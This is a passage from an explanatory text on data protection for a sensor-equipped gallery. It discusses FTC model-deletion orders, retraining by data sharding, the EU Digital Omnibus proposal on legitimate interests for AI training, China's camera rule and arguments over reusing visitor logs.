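American regulators have made a company delete models it developed with customers' data. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition, which it sold to other businesses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused it of misleading people about face recognition and of keeping the photographs of customers who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photographs, face templates it had made without express consent, and the models it had developed with users' pictures.

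The FTC's 2023 case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, involved a setting closer to a sensor-equipped room. Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters, and staff followed, searched or accused customers whom the system had wrongly matched. The settlement banned the chain from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the pictures and any models or algorithms derived from them, and tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

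Amazon kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa speakers indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and argued that the recordings helped to improve speech recognition. In 2023 it agreed to pay $25 million and to stop training its algorithms on data that parents had asked it to delete.

These orders came from settlements over deception, unfairness or, in Alexa's case, a law on children's data, and they do not create a general American duty to delete models. The federal government has also become less willing to restrict AI companies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the FTC to review past orders that burden AI innovation. That December, the agency set aside its order against Rytr, a writing tool, though that order had not required Rytr to delete a model. Texas has also relaxed its biometric law, which since January 2026 has largely exempted the training of AI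 models, unless somebody uses the system to identify particular people.

Deleting a whole model is excessive if only one visitor withdraws. The gallery could retrain it without her data, but would have to start again if another visitor withdrew the next day. It could instead divide the training data into, say, 20 groups, train a small model on each and combine their outputs by majority vote. It would then have to retrain only the model trained on her data, which is about a twentieth of the work. It would also need to know which recordings were hers, which is difficult if the log has no names.

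### The proposed EU rule on AI training

The Digital Omnibus, the EU's pending package of amendments, would also add an article to the GDPR confirming that organisations may rely on legitimate interests to develop, train and operate AI without asking for consent.

The member states have changed their position on the article at least twice. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a new draft explicitly rejected it. About five weeks later, Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*, found similar language to the article in a draft dated 21 May. The position that the Council of the EU agreed on 21 October contains it as Article 88 bis.

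*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the new article would settle a dispute among lawyers over whether companies may rely on legitimate interests for AI training, as they already do. An organisation would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, who could object. A narrow exception covers special-category data, such as health data, that end up in a training set by accident. The developer must delete them when it finds them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from other companies. A gallery could perhaps use this exception for a tremor that happens to appear among thousands of recorded skeletons, but it could not use it to collect wheelchair users' paths on purpose.

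By contrast, *AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, argues that the article would assume a company's interest outweighs people's rights whenever AI is involved, including for data collected decades ago. It adds that the GDPR already contains the promised safeguards. That is correct for the right to object to a use based on legitimate interests, so the safeguards offer the gallery's visitors little that is new. noyb's first claim is less certain, because Cornelißen reports that the weighing of interests remains. If the wording survives, courts will probably have to decide the question.

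White also cites an industry lawyer, Lokke Moerel of Morrison & Foerster, who thinks the Commission's original version would create more problems than it solved.

None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that the European Parliament expects to agree its own in February 2027. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the Parliament's political groups as still far apart. Until the two institutions reach a deal, a gallery that wants to train a model has to pass the existing tests. Even after a deal, a legal basis for training would not make training compatible with the purpose for which an old log was collected, so the gallery would probably still need to answer the five questions about purpose.

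According to Cornelißen, under the Council's text coded data would not be personal for a company that buys them and cannot identify anyone, but passing them to somebody who can would again count as processing personal data. This closes much of the gap in the Commission's version.

### China's rule on cameras in public places

Article 26 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only if they are needed for public security and a clear sign is put up. Whoever installs them may use the images and identifying features only for public security, unless the person recorded gives separate consent, meaning consent to that particular use rather than to a bundle of terms.

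On paper this is stricter than the European test. A European shopping centre with security cameras could argue that studying crowded exits is compatible with the cameras' original purpose, while a Chinese one would need each shopper's agreement. Read literally, the article hardly allows an artwork to film its audience in a public place at all, although it is less clear whether using a depth camera that produces no ordinary picture counts as collecting images.

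The rule restrains shops far more than it restrains the state, because public security is a broad purpose that the police help to define. Regulations in force since April 2025 require public security video systems to keep recordings for at least 30 days, and then delete them if they have served their purpose. French law instead sets a maximum of one month for recordings from authorised cameras in public places.

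### Whether operators should be able to reuse more

Deleting logs on a strict deadline destroys information that could help people. The sensors have already recorded the visitors, so reusing the log intrudes less, in one sense, than recording a new group. Paid performers do not move like tired parents or people with a limp, and a model trained only on performers may fail the visitors who most need it to work. Researchers also cannot know in advance which questions will matter. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft that later versions have replaced, similarly argued that an organisation weighing its interests against people's rights should consider whether the use benefits those people and society, for example by removing bias from a system or making a service more accessible.

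Restrictions on reuse can also be unfair to small operators. A large technology company can record thousands of volunteers, while a small gallery may have only its own log. If reuse is too difficult, only rich companies will be able to build systems that work for everybody.

Accessibility is a good reason to reuse logs, but it justifies less reuse than it seems to. Suppose 1% of visitors, or six a day, use a wheelchair, and the software fails to detect a fifth of them. Keeping the skeleton archive longer would not reveal this, because it leaves out the people the software missed. Someone would have to check the original depth images. In a month of 25 opening days, about 150 wheelchair users visit, which is enough to estimate the failure rate at between 14% and 26%. The gallery therefore needs either a month of carefully protected depth images, kept to answer a clear question and deleted by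 a set date, or a few wheelchair users who are willing to test the room.

EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, written by a network of digital rights groups about the same Council text, objects to the wider argument. It warns that a general promise of "appropriate safeguards" cannot replace asking whether a new purpose fits the old one. It also denies that training is a purpose in its own right, because a model is always trained for some use. This point is useful for the gallery, because a visitor who is told only "We want to train a model" does not know whether the record of her walk will help to light a room or help a shop to recognise her.

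Easier reuse may also disadvantage small operators. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, thinks it would mainly benefit companies that have spent years collecting data, and most galleries would be selling to such companies rather than competing with them.

Reuse is easiest to defend when the people recorded can choose whether to allow it. If 5% of visitors agreed to donate their skeleton data for training after the exit replay described earlier, the gallery would have 9,000 recordings a year. The sample would be imperfect because shy people and those in a hurry would be missing, but the Nancy researchers published a useful dataset with only 51 people.
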